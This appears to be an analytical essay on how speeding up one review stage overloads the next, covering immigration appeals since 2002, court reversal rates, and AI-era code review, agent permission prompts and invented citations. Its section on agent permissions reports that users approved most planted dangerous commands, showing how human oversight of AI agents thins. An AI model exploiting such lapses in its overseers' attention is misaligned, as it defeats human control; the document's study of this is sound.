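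## Clearing one backlog by moving it to the next reviewer

Many reviewers work in the middle of a chain, where people who lose at one stage can ask for another review at the next. A reviewer who decides faster and explains less saves time, but more cases may then go on to the next reviewer, and each may take longer there. The US Department of Justice shifted work to the federal appeal courts in this way in 2002, when it sped up its own immigration appeals. In 2026 it came within a day of doing so again in a more extreme form.

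### The Board of Immigration Appeals in 2002

Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice. They hear witnesses and usually dictate a decision as soon as the hearing ends. People ordered to leave the country can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the same department. Those who lose there can petition a federal court of appeals.

Until 1999, three Board members reviewed every appeal. That year the department began letting a single member decide some kinds of cases by "affirmance without opinion", a standard two-sentence order. A member who issued one approved the immigration judge's result but not necessarily the reasoning.

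In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. The next month, as Huang (2011) describes in *Lightened Scrutiny*, the Board's chair extended the short procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. In August, the Justice Department issued a final rule that made single-member decisions the norm. Three-member panels would hear only certain cases, such as those that needed a precedent or involved a clear mistake of fact. The department also barred the Board from deciding facts afresh and cut its seats from 23 to 11.

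The first two rows below come from *A More Perfect System* (Ashcroft and Kobach, 2009), in which the former Attorney General and his chief adviser on immigration law defend the reforms. The next two come from *Board of Immigration Appeals* (Dorsey & Whitney, 2003), a law firm's study for the American Bar Association. The last comes from *The Second Circuit's "New Asylum Seekers"* (Palmer, 2006), by a staff attorney at one of the courts that received the petitions.

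| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the Board completed per month | 2,649 (fiscal year 2001) | 4,314 (fiscal year 2003) |
| Cases waiting at the Board | 57,949 (February 2002) | about 28,000 (January 2006) |
| Decisions in the immigrant's favour | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| Share of Board decisions taken to federal court | about 5% (October 2001) | about 15% (October 2002) |
| Petitions to federal courts per month | about 150 | about 770 |

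The Board reduced its own backlog quickly, cutting the number of cases more than a year old from 38,843 to 10,117 in fifteen months. The federal judiciary's newsletter, which Huang quotes, reported that the Board "doubled production" almost immediately, but the yearly averages show a rise of only 63 percent.

The reason immigrants began to lose more often is less clear. Dorsey & Whitney found that affirmances without opinion rose from 10 percent of decisions to more than half, starting just after the department proposed the reforms, while immigrants' success rate fell. Ashcroft and Kobach put the share at over 58 percent in fiscal year 2001, before the reforms. (Elsewhere they report that the Board decided 15,372 of that year's 31,789 cases under the short procedure, which is 48 percent.) The two sides may have counted different kinds of case. If short orders were already that common before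 the reforms, they cannot by themselves explain the fall in the success rate.

The success rate may have dropped for other reasons. Board members knew that the department was about to remove some of them, and those it did remove had ruled for immigrants more often than those who stayed. The Board may also have cleared the weakest appeals first, which would have lowered the success rate even if members treated every case as before.

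### Why so many more people went to court

The Board's higher output explains only a small part of the rise in petitions. If the share of decisions taken to court had stayed the same, the 63 percent increase in decisions would have raised petitions from 150 a month to about 245. But the share also tripled, which brings the total to about 730 a month (150 × 1.63 × 3), close to the 770 that Palmer reports.

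The share tripled partly because more people lost, but also because those who lost became about two and a half times as likely to petition. When a quarter of the decisions favoured the immigrant, there were 75 losses in every 100 decisions, and about 5 of them went to court. When only a tenth favoured the immigrant, there were 90 losses. About 6 of those would have gone to court at the old rate, but 15 did.

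Palmer mentions two possible reasons for this. Fewer of the people who lost may have been in detention, and immigration lawyers may have changed their habits, partly because they were dissatisfied with the Board's procedures. Another possible reason is suggested by Ashcroft and Kobach's argument that the backlog itself had attracted hopeless appeals, because an appeal could gain someone extra years in the country. Once the Board started deciding quickly, anyone who wanted more time had a reason to go to court instead. Better opinions from the Board might have satisfied people who felt that nobody had considered their case, but would have done little to stop people who only wanted to delay their removal.

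At least some of the petitions had merit. Adkins-Blanch, Brown and colleagues (2026) recall in *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges in Opposition to RIN 1125-AB37* that the courts sent a large number of cases back. The fourteen signatories all served on the Board between 2015 and 2025, and one was also a member when the earlier surge began.

Each petition probably also took the courts longer, because they were now reviewing what the former Board members call the first draft of a dictated decision, without a Board opinion to explain it. The Board used to work out which of the immigration judge's grounds would hold up under the relevant circuit's law, which saved the courts work even when the Board left the result unchanged.

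In October 2003 the American Bar Association (2003) called on the Board to discard the new procedures, partly to reduce the backlog in the federal courts. But by Ashcroft and Kobach's count, eleven federal circuits heard challenges to the procedures in 2003 and 2004 and rejected them all, because the Constitution does not guarantee an appeal within a government department.

Only part of the Board's backlog moved to the courts. Most of the petitions went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Adkins-Blanch and colleagues describe the surge in general terms, but Newman (2017), in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*, gives the number of pending appeals from federal agencies in each court, nearly all of them immigration cases. From January 2002 to the end of 2004, the number rose from 312 to 4,924 in the Second Circuit and from 1,049 to 6,509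 in the Ninth. Together, the two courts gained about 10,000 pending cases, while the Board's backlog shrank by about 30,000 over a somewhat longer period.

Most people who lost at the Board therefore never went to court. But each petition needed three federal judges, while a single Board member now decided most appeals. The surge may also have affected how closely the courts examined unrelated civil appeals.

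### The Second Circuit's non-argument calendar

The Second Circuit received 173 immigration petitions in fiscal year 2001 and 2,550 in 2005. Its total filings grew by 56 percent, and Palmer calculates that they would have grown by only 3 percent if immigration petitions had stayed level. The court had thirteen judgeships throughout.

Inside the court, too, speeding up one step overloaded the next. At first the petitions caused little trouble, because the government often took over a year to send the records of the immigration hearings. As the records arrived, the cases went to the court's mediators, who tried to get the two sides to settle. By 2004 the mediators had more cases than they could handle, even though the court hired another one part-time and recruited volunteers. In 2005 the Department of Justice found a way to deliver records on CD-ROM within weeks. The court expected thousands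 of cases to become ready at once, so it stopped routine mediation in asylum appeals.

The judges then had to deal with the cases themselves. The Second Circuit had a tradition of hearing argument in almost every appeal, but at the start of October 2005 it created a non-argument calendar for people challenging a denial of asylum. It worked like this:

1. A staff attorney wrote a memo on the case and a proposed order. The court hired eight extra attorneys who worked only on these appeals.
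2. The case went to a panel of three judges, who considered it one after another.
3. Any of the three could move it to the regular calendar, where a new panel would hear argument.
4. Otherwise the panel decided it, usually within three weeks and in a short order that set no precedent.

Four panels generally sat each week, each with twelve cases. The court's immigration backlog fell from 5,164 to 3,242 in eight months. Palmer, who helped create the attorneys' unit and ran it for a year, attributes the drop to all the changes together, including faster delivery of records and a stricter policy of dismissing petitions when the brief was late. The court also published 74 immigration opinions in those eight months, more than in any earlier full year, so the short track did not stop it from developing the law.

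The judges moved fewer cases to the regular calendar over time, from 109 in 2006 to 13 in 2016. Newman, a judge of the court, explains that the judges had settled most of the legal questions by then, and that the remaining petitions mostly challenged findings that an asylum-seeker was not believable. That may well be right, but transfers would also fall if judges had begun to trust the staff attorneys' memos too readily.

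The Second Circuit's pending appeals from agencies were down to 732 by June 2016, while the Ninth Circuit still had 4,890. Newman presents this as evidence that the Second Circuit coped better. The court could also speed up more easily than the Board without overloading another reviewer, because the Supreme Court takes so few cases. If the short track led to more wrong denials, most of them would stand, and no other court's backlog would grow as a warning.

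### Dismissal by default

After 2005 the Board went back to writing more opinions. Adkins-Blanch and colleagues report that affirmances without opinion fell to 3 or 4 percent of its decisions. The Board's backlog eventually returned and grew from 37,285 appeals at the end of fiscal year 2015 to 202,946 ten years later.

In February 2026 the department published *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), a rule from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts and the Board. With a few exceptions, such as appeals about bail, the Board would have dismissed every new appeal within 15 days unless its members voted to hear it. One member would either dismiss the appeal "without further consideration" or refer it to the full Board. A referred appeal would count as dismissed unless a majority of the permanent members voted to accept it within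 10 days of its filing.

In 2002 the single member at least had to conclude that the immigration judge had reached the correct result, whereas under the 2026 rule the Board could dismiss an appeal without anyone judging whether the result was correct. The department promised that the Board would consider "the entire record before it", but the immigration court would forward its records only for appeals that the Board had not dismissed.

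The department argued that the Board could no longer keep up by ordinary means. It said adding members had not helped, since the Board completed 8,405 cases with 28 members in the first quarter of fiscal year 2025 and 11,473 with no more than 19, including temporary ones, in the last quarter. It argued that dismissing appeals by default would let members concentrate on the existing backlog and on new legal questions. Immigrants could go to federal court within weeks instead of waiting years for a Board decision that the department expected would almost always go against them. The department reported that the Board had upheld only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits between October 2023 and mid-September 2025.

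The former Board members dispute this last figure. They believe the department counted only the cases that the Board's computer system recorded as "sustained". The Board can seldom settle disputed facts, so when it finds a mistake, it often has to send the case back to the immigration judge, and the system records a remand. For example, an immigration judge might refuse asylum because the application came too late. If the Board decides it was on time, the judge must still consider whether to grant asylum. The immigrant has won the appeal, but the department's count would not include it.

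Adkins-Blanch and colleagues found more than 450 successful appeals among the Board's publicly available decisions, in a period about nine months shorter than the department's. Even 450 is less than 1 percent of 55,065, so this alone does not refute the claim that the Board rarely upholds an appeal. The remands matter more, because the former members think the department left out thousands of cases, perhaps tens of thousands, that the Board had sent back because of an error. The department acknowledged that the Board remands cases for many reasons but did not report how many remands corrected a mistake. Without that number, the 123 cases are poor evidence that the Board's review makes no difference.

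The department did not expect a significant increase in petitions to the federal courts. It reasoned that people who would have lost at the Board would petition as before, and that federal courts cannot review decisions in the immigrant's favour. This overlooks immigrants who would have won their appeals and so had no reason to go to court under the old procedure. The Board would dismiss many of their appeals under the new one, leaving them with an order to leave the country and a strong case for a petition. If 10 of 100 appellants would have won at the Board and 15 of the other 90 would have petitioned, petitions could rise from 15 to 25.

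The department conceded that deciding more appeals each year could lead to more petitions, but thought speed was more important. People filed nearly 100,000 appeals with the Board in fiscal year 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. If 15 percent of them went on to court, as in October 2002, there would be about 15,000 petitions a year. The regional appeal courts received 41,824 appeals of all kinds that year. Some of the 15,000 would have reached the courts anyway, but the rest would arrive much sooner, without a Board opinion or even the parties' briefs to the Board.

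Five non-profit groups that represent or advise immigrants sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down key parts of the rule on 8 March 2026, the day before it was due to take effect (*Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, 2026). The department had claimed that it did not have to consult the public first, because the rule was procedural and concerned foreign affairs. The court held that the department could not restrict access to review so severely without first inviting comments. It let some smaller changes go ahead, including a requirement that both sides file their briefs at the same time.

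The ruling was based mainly on the lack of consultation, so it did not settle whether the department could adopt dismissal by default after consulting the public. The Brennan Center thought the government was likely to appeal.

### Faster coding and more reported flaws

AI can create a similar queue by speeding up work at a stage before review. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At those rates, a project that used to make 100 changes for every 10 releases would now make 280 for every 13. Some of the extra changes may be waiting for review or testing. But the releases may also have become larger, or programmers may be making many small changes that users hardly notice. Downloads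 did not rise to match the extra coding, so much of it may not have led to software that more people wanted.

The evidence of a queue is clearer in software security. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's programs. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the programs' maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 percent of these 5,083 flaws were listed as fixed. Some maintainers may have been working on a fix, or may have finished one that the ledger did not yet show. Even so, finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them.

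Maintainers have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a correction and test that it breaks nothing else. Suppose they have 40 hours a week for this and need four hours per flaw. If an AI team reports 50 flaws a week, the maintainers fix 10, and the queue grows by 40. If the team reports 25 but sends a tested correction with each, the maintainers might need an hour and a half per flaw. They could then fix all 25 in under 38 hours, two and a half times as many as before.

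### Timing the whole chain

The same calculation applies when people review AI output in two stages. Suppose a junior reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of 100 AI-written contracts, which takes 50 hours. Clients dispute five of the contracts, and a senior reviewer spends two hours on each dispute, bringing the total to 60 hours.

Now suppose the junior reviewer spends only 10 minutes on each contract and stops writing down reasons. The first stage takes less than 17 hours, a third of the time it took before. But clients now dispute 15 contracts, and the senior reviewer needs three hours for each because there are no notes to start from. The whole job takes almost 62 hours, and the senior reviewer's share rises from 10 hours to 45.

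A company that timed only the junior reviewer would think it had made review much more efficient. To judge the change properly, it has to add up the hours at both stages and count the contracts still waiting at each. If the senior reviewer still has only 10 hours for disputes, 12 of the 15 will not be finished.

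## How scrutiny falls without anyone deciding to lower it

The surge of immigration petitions after 2002 may have changed the outcomes of unrelated cases. Huang studied civil appeals, such as contract, copyright and civil rights cases, in the two courts that received most of the petitions. As the petitions piled up, both courts overturned fewer of the trial judges' decisions in these cases. As far as anyone knows, nobody at either court had decided to review them less closely.

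Some judges had long suspected that this could happen. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1996 that heavy caseloads had made appeals courts defer more to trial judges, though ten years later he thought the courts had coped "relatively painlessly". It is hard to tell from long-term figures whether heavier caseloads increased deference. Reversal rates fell as caseloads grew, but they would also have fallen if most of the additional appeals were weak.

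### Civil appeals during the surge

Huang avoided this problem by measuring cases that the surge should not have changed. Immigration petitions bypass the district courts, so they could affect a civil appeal only by using up the appeals court's time. Huang left out criminal appeals and prisoners' suits because the law on them was changing in those years.

For each quarter from late 1997 to September 2005, Huang calculated the share of completed civil appeals in which the court overturned or sent back at least part of the decision. The petitions had raised the caseloads of the Second and Ninth Circuits by more than 40 percent. The other nine courts in the study received far fewer, so their reversal rates provide an estimate of what would have happened without the surge. If the rate fell by 5 points in a flooded court and by 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect of the surge would be the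 difference, 4 points. The actual rate in the other nine courts stayed fairly flat.

From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed an average of about 10 percent of civil appeals, and the Ninth about 13 percent. Three years into the surge, the reversal rate in each court was about 4 percentage points lower than at the start, or about 40 fewer reversals per 1,000 civil appeals.

| Civil appeals counted | Change in the Second Circuit (points) | Change in the Ninth Circuit (points) |
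|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 | −3.9 to −4.2 |
| Only those in which every party had a lawyer | −4.8 to −5.1 | −4.5 to −4.7 |
| The same, without cases involving the federal government | −6.0 to −6.7 | −3.6 to −4.0 |
| All, if earlier trends had continued | −5.1 to −5.3 | −5.4 |

The ranges come from assuming that the surge took either six months or a year to have an effect. The estimates in the last row are larger because reversal rates in the two courts had been rising before the surge. Huang relies mainly on the smaller estimates because that rise may only have been the Second Circuit recovering from an earlier crisis.

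Huang found this pattern only in the two flooded courts. With so few, it could be a coincidence, but if two of the eleven courts had shown such a fall for unrelated reasons, the chance that they would be the two flooded ones is one in 55.

### A court short of judges

In an earlier crisis at the Second Circuit, five of the court's thirteen seats became vacant between 1996 and early 1998, and the Senate held up the replacements. The chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals of civil decisions fell sharply, then rebounded after four new judges arrived between June and October 1998. Losing judges leaves a court less time for each case, just as receiving more cases does, and the effect on reversals was similar.

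The rebound also makes a political explanation unlikely. Republican presidents had appointed four of the five judges who left, and President Clinton appointed the replacements. The share of judges appointed by Democrats therefore rose both when reversals fell and when they recovered. During the later surge, the neighbouring Third Circuit gained judges appointed by President Bush at about the same rate as the Second, but its reversals held steady.

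Huang found little sign that the appeals themselves had become weaker. The number of civil appeals declined gently in the flooded courts, as it did elsewhere. The effect remained when Huang excluded cases with unrepresented people, which courts handle differently, and also when Huang excluded cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration petitions. However, the courts' database contains little about each case, so a change in quality that happened only in these two courts could have gone undetected.

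### Were the extra affirmances mistakes?

Huang's figures show that outcomes changed, but not how. Judge Ruggero Aldisert warned that affirming is tempting under pressure because a reversal requires a researched opinion. Judge Patricia Wald said that busy courts reject many appeals because the appellant did not raise the point properly at the earlier stage, which usually helps the side that won there. Staff attorneys or visiting judges may have done more of the work. The courts may also have postponed hard cases, although reversal rates fell even when Huang grouped appeals by filing date. All of this could happen without anyone choosing to be more lenient, and Judge Newman told Huang that a conscious change was unlikely.

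The figures also don't show that the extra affirmances were wrong. Huang suggests that lighter scrutiny may have been a sensible adaptation, because an appeal court's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think. Suppose appeal judges are inclined to disagree with the trial judge in 100 cases. If they have time to study the cases and are right in 70, reversing all 100 corrects 70 errors and introduces 30. If they are rushed and right in only 40, reversing them all corrects 40 errors and introduces 60, so they would do better to affirm, though this leaves 40 wrong decisions in place.

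Huang calls this an "integrity dilemma" because forcing an overloaded court to reverse as often as the other courts could make its results less accurate. But this defence of lighter scrutiny assumes that judges affirm because they doubt their own hurried view. If they affirm because it takes less writing, they will also affirm some decisions they would have recognised as wrong.

Evidence from patent examination suggests that time pressure can lower quality. When US patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. According to Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that promoted examiners search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that these patents are less likely to be valid. Examiners have to give reasons for refusing a patent, so a hurried examiner, like a hurried judge, may drift towards the decision that takes less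 explaining. But promotion can also bring other changes, such as less supervision, which might explain part of the result. Howell's study of published state court opinions found that adding judges had no clear effect on reversals.

### Silent splits

Federal appeals courts sometimes disagree openly about the standard of review, as they did in asylum cases until *Urias-Orellana*. The Supreme Court can find such disagreements by reading the courts' opinions. Huang points out that courts may also have "silent splits", in which two courts both say that they reverse a trial judge's choice only for abuse of discretion, but the busier one finds abuse less often.

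To detect this, someone would have to compare many decisions from both courts and allow for differences in the cases. The Supreme Court is unlikely to make that comparison, since its law clerks almost always recommend against hearing complaints that a court stated the right standard but misapplied it. When a court changes its stated standard, others can see the change and object. Until at least 2001 the Second Circuit said it decided mixed questions of law and fact afresh, but by 2005 it said it might defer on some of them.

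Appellants apparently did not notice the drift either. They filed about as many civil appeals as the earlier trend suggested, even during the emergency of 1998, which the court had announced publicly. An appellant who looked up recent decisions on the same issue would have found too few to reveal a four-point fall.

### A company that doubled its code

The same thing can happen in software, because a rule that a second engineer must approve every change doesn't specify how long the review should take. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they go in.

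The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

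| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 later, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to roughly 65. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. The extra work went almost entirely into quick approvals, though reviewers apparently did not become lazier.

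Part of this decline came from company policy, which introduced AI reviewers and later allowed some changes to be approved automatically. The remaining human review seems to have declined gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. But an engineer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

A closer parallel to Huang's study would test whether code written without AI also got less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) comes close to such a test, using public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Among pull requests with no trace of AI, about 80 percent had a human review both in early 2024 and in the second quarter of 2026. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their earlier level.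 For pull requests with traces of AI, they fell to 36 percent of the same level.

As with a silent split, the share of changes reviewed stayed the same while the reviews became thinner. The comparison is less clean than Huang's because many programmers use AI without leaving a trace, so the first group must contain some AI-written code. Regular contributors were also submitting 183 percent more code at the median. Someone who submits 2.83 times as much code and gets 46 percent as many comments per line receives about 30 percent more total comments. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes, but it suggests that reviewers were spreading a similar effort over much more code.

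*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in public projects got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at changes that people made together with AI, also in public projects. Contributors with no responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect reviewers to be more careful with outsiders.

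When people do review AI-written code, however, they seem to take more trouble over it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than similar ones and took about 20 percent longer from first review to completion. Scrutiny therefore falls mainly because reviewers have too much code to read all of it this carefully.

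### What a revert can detect

Despite the thinner review, reverts (pull requests that remove an earlier change) declined slightly as a share of all the company's pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is fairly good evidence of that, because if half the new code had failed on its first day, engineers would have had to remove it.

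But engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault in it, and usually only while removing the change is easier than repairing it. If they find the fault three months later, they will probably fix it with a new change. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works but is hard for the next programmer to understand. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintenance problems.

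The revert rate also depends on how closely people look. Naito expresses this in a formula. If *V* items arrive, a share *p* contain an error, and people detect a share *d* of those errors, then they see *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). Applied to reverts, with invented numbers, this gives:

| Situation | Changes | Faulty | Faults people notice | Reverts | Revert rate | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
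| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 | 2% | 30 |
| More code of the same quality, checked as well | 2,000 | 5% | 40% | 40 | 2% | 60 |
| More code of lower quality, checked less | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 40 | 2% | 160 |

The company's flat revert rate fits either of the last two rows. AI changed both how people wrote the code and how closely they read it, so their effects on the revert rate could cancel out. Huang could learn more from a change in reversals. The surge gave trial judges no reason to make fewer errors in civil cases, so when reversals fell, the most likely explanation was that the appeal courts were catching fewer errors or deferring more.

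### Ninety-seven percent approval

People who run AI agents make many more decisions than code reviewers do, and each decision is much smaller. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39 percent of plans, perhaps because plans come up less often and users have opinions about them.

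Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approved certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous request. An outside firm hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when they appeared after 50 or more other requests.

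Fatigue from approving requests could explain the drop, though testers who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. But fatigue cannot be the main problem, since even early in a session people approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may have approved out of habit, not understood the command, or trusted the agent not to ask for anything harmful. They also had less to lose in a test environment than someone working on their own files.

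Anthropic was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked, so they did worst on the commands that most needed a second check. Using both together would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the automated check alone.

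### Reliance and loss of skill

Researchers have long argued that people who supervise a usually reliable machine stop checking it. Naito adds that better AI can make this worse, since inspectors are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Even people who distrust AI in general may still approve a particular piece of its work because checking would take too long. Naito cites experiments in which people judged the same text to be less accurate when it was labeled as AI-written, whether or not the text was true.

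Some reviewers now depend on AI even to see what they are supposed to check. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who admits, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam believes researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take responsibility for AI-driven work.

People may become less able to check work that they never practise doing themselves. Bodkin and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not finish significantly faster on average. In a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with AI remembered less of them. Both studies involved people doing or learning a task, so they are more direct evidence about how future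 reviewers will learn than about whether experienced ones lose their skill.

The cause matters because a night's rest restores a tired reviewer but doesn't help one who never learned to read the code. The Second Circuit's reversals rebounded soon after its empty seats were filled, which suggests its judges had lacked time rather than ability.

### Invented references in accepted papers

Scientific papers offer a simple test of review, because a reference to a nonexistent publication is plainly an error and anyone can look it up. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Its staff then checked the references that the software could not find. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 invented references they identified in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned. Three to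 five experts had reviewed each paper.

Other counts suggest a larger problem. Naito cites a study by Russinovich and colleagues (2026), which found at least two probably invented references in about one in twenty papers accepted by NeurIPS and a security conference in 2025. Such a large gap suggests the two searches differed in what they could find or what they counted as invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 papers with invented references at computational linguistics conferences, with a sharp rise in 2025. The paper suggests that reviewers with heavy workloads and little time cannot always check references.

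Conferences seldom publish the papers they reject, so these studies cover mainly accepted papers and cannot show what share of invented references reviewers caught. The studies also don't show that reviewers have become less careful, because reviewers probably never looked up every reference. If a paper has 50 references, one of them invented, and four reviewers each look up five at random, the chance that all four miss the invented one is 66 percent (0.9 to the power of 4).

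That hardly mattered when few authors made up references. Reviewers could assume that a correctly formatted reference was real and spend their time on the experiments. AI has made that assumption less safe, so reviewers who work as they did in 2020 will now let more errors through. Judges can make the same assumption. Naito mentions a Georgia trial court whose order relied on nonexistent decisions from a lawyer's filing. An appeal court set the order aside in June 2025.

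## How far the record of the courts applies to AI

People have reviewed AI output in large amounts for only a few years, so most of the long-run evidence about triage comes from courts. The argument for applying that evidence to AI has five steps:

1. Reviewers have a limited number of hours for careful reading.
2. More work arrives than they can read carefully in those hours.
3. They respond by sorting the work, delegating the reading and shortening the decisions.
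4. These responses lower the quality of review without the institution noticing.
5. Reviewers of AI output work in similar enough conditions for the same to happen to them.

The courts' record supports these claims well, except the one about quality. Huang found that two overloaded courts overturned fewer decisions, apparently without noticing, but could not show that the extra affirmances were wrong. In Louisiana, the judges reportedly stopped reading some petitions altogether, but everyone at the courthouse knew. These cases show that courts can give cases much less scrutiny for years before outsiders find out, but not that triage always makes review worse.

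### Whether reviewers of AI are under the same pressure

Reading time seems to be running short faster with AI than it did in the courts. Filings per judgeship roughly doubled in about 28 years after 1950. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled within 28 months. Naito mentions an even sharper jump at the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

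Naito also shows that a load that grows by a fixed percentage each year must eventually overtake a staff that grows by a fixed number of people. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff once delays the shortage by only 2.6 years (1.3 to the power of 2.6 is about 2). But the load may not keep growing this way. Appeal filings fell for years after 2005, and Naito assumes the growth rates in the model instead of estimating them.

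Reviewers of AI output also respond much as judges did. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 79 percent of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, and between 13 and 23 percent let it produce review comments on its own.

The people who submit the most seem to get the least human review. In the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, people who ran fleets of AI agents got a human review for fewer than 30 percent of their changes, down from about 50 percent in early 2024. Changes with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review than other changes. That gap disappeared when the study gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive contributors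 accounted for it.

### Reviewing without an opponent

An appeal judge starts with one side's list of alleged errors and the other side's answer to it. An engineer who receives four hundred lines of AI-written code usually has no such list and must find the faults before judging them. In this respect, reviewing AI output is harder than hearing an appeal, and a short review is likely to miss more.

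Default judgments are a closer parallel, because the court has to check the creditor's papers without help from the defendant. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6 percent of debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues report that court staff there review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. Each file is about 55 pages long, and staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking it against more than a dozen legal requirements.

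If the audit's 4 percent rate of serious defects held across 30,000 cases, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 judgments a year. The law students who did the audit took 14.1 minutes per case, so reviewing every request at their pace would take about 7,050 hours a year instead of 2,000. The court's attorneys know the forms better and might need less time. Most of the people who lost had never taken part in the case, so few were likely to point out a mistake. The audit shows that a court can make many errors of this kind without hearing about them. It doesn't show that review had got worse, since nobody had measured it before.

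Some AI output does have an opponent. A lawyer who receives the other side's AI-written brief has a strong incentive to check its citations. Reviewers can also create an opponent by asking a second AI system to list objections, which gives them specific claims to check. They would still miss errors that neither system recognises, and AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than people's do.

### Who can slow the flow

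A company whose agents write too much code can run fewer agents, so it can avoid an overload that a court would have to accept. Naito similarly distinguishes institutions that control their own volume, such as a hospital whose staff use AI for diagnosis, from those that accept work from anyone, such as a patent office.

Journals and software projects are somewhere in between, because they cannot stop outsiders from producing work but can refuse to look at it. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after poor AI-generated reports had taken up much of their time. Courts have much less freedom to refuse cases because people have a right to bring them.

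A company may also have reasons not to slow down. The company that He and colleagues studied put no limits on its engineers' use of AI and measured success by the number of changes merged per engineer. That number showed the gain in output but not who had reviewed the changes. Appeal judges may want to clear their dockets, but nobody gives them a target of doubling the number of decisions they affirm.

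### Tests and extra reviewers

A company can give the same task to ten agents and compare the results, but a judge can't repeat a trial to see whether the outcome changes. A company can also run a program against thousands of tests and, for some software, obtain a proof that a computer checks. Where such checks cover everything that matters, people don't need to read each item, and the courts' experience is a poor guide to reviewing AI output.

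In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that AI agents do well at software partly because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to assess it, and a long-term plan has no known right answer to compare it with. Even in software, tests cover only what someone thought to test. Schreiber and Tippe (2025) found that AI-written code can pass its tests and still contain security holes or be hard to maintain.

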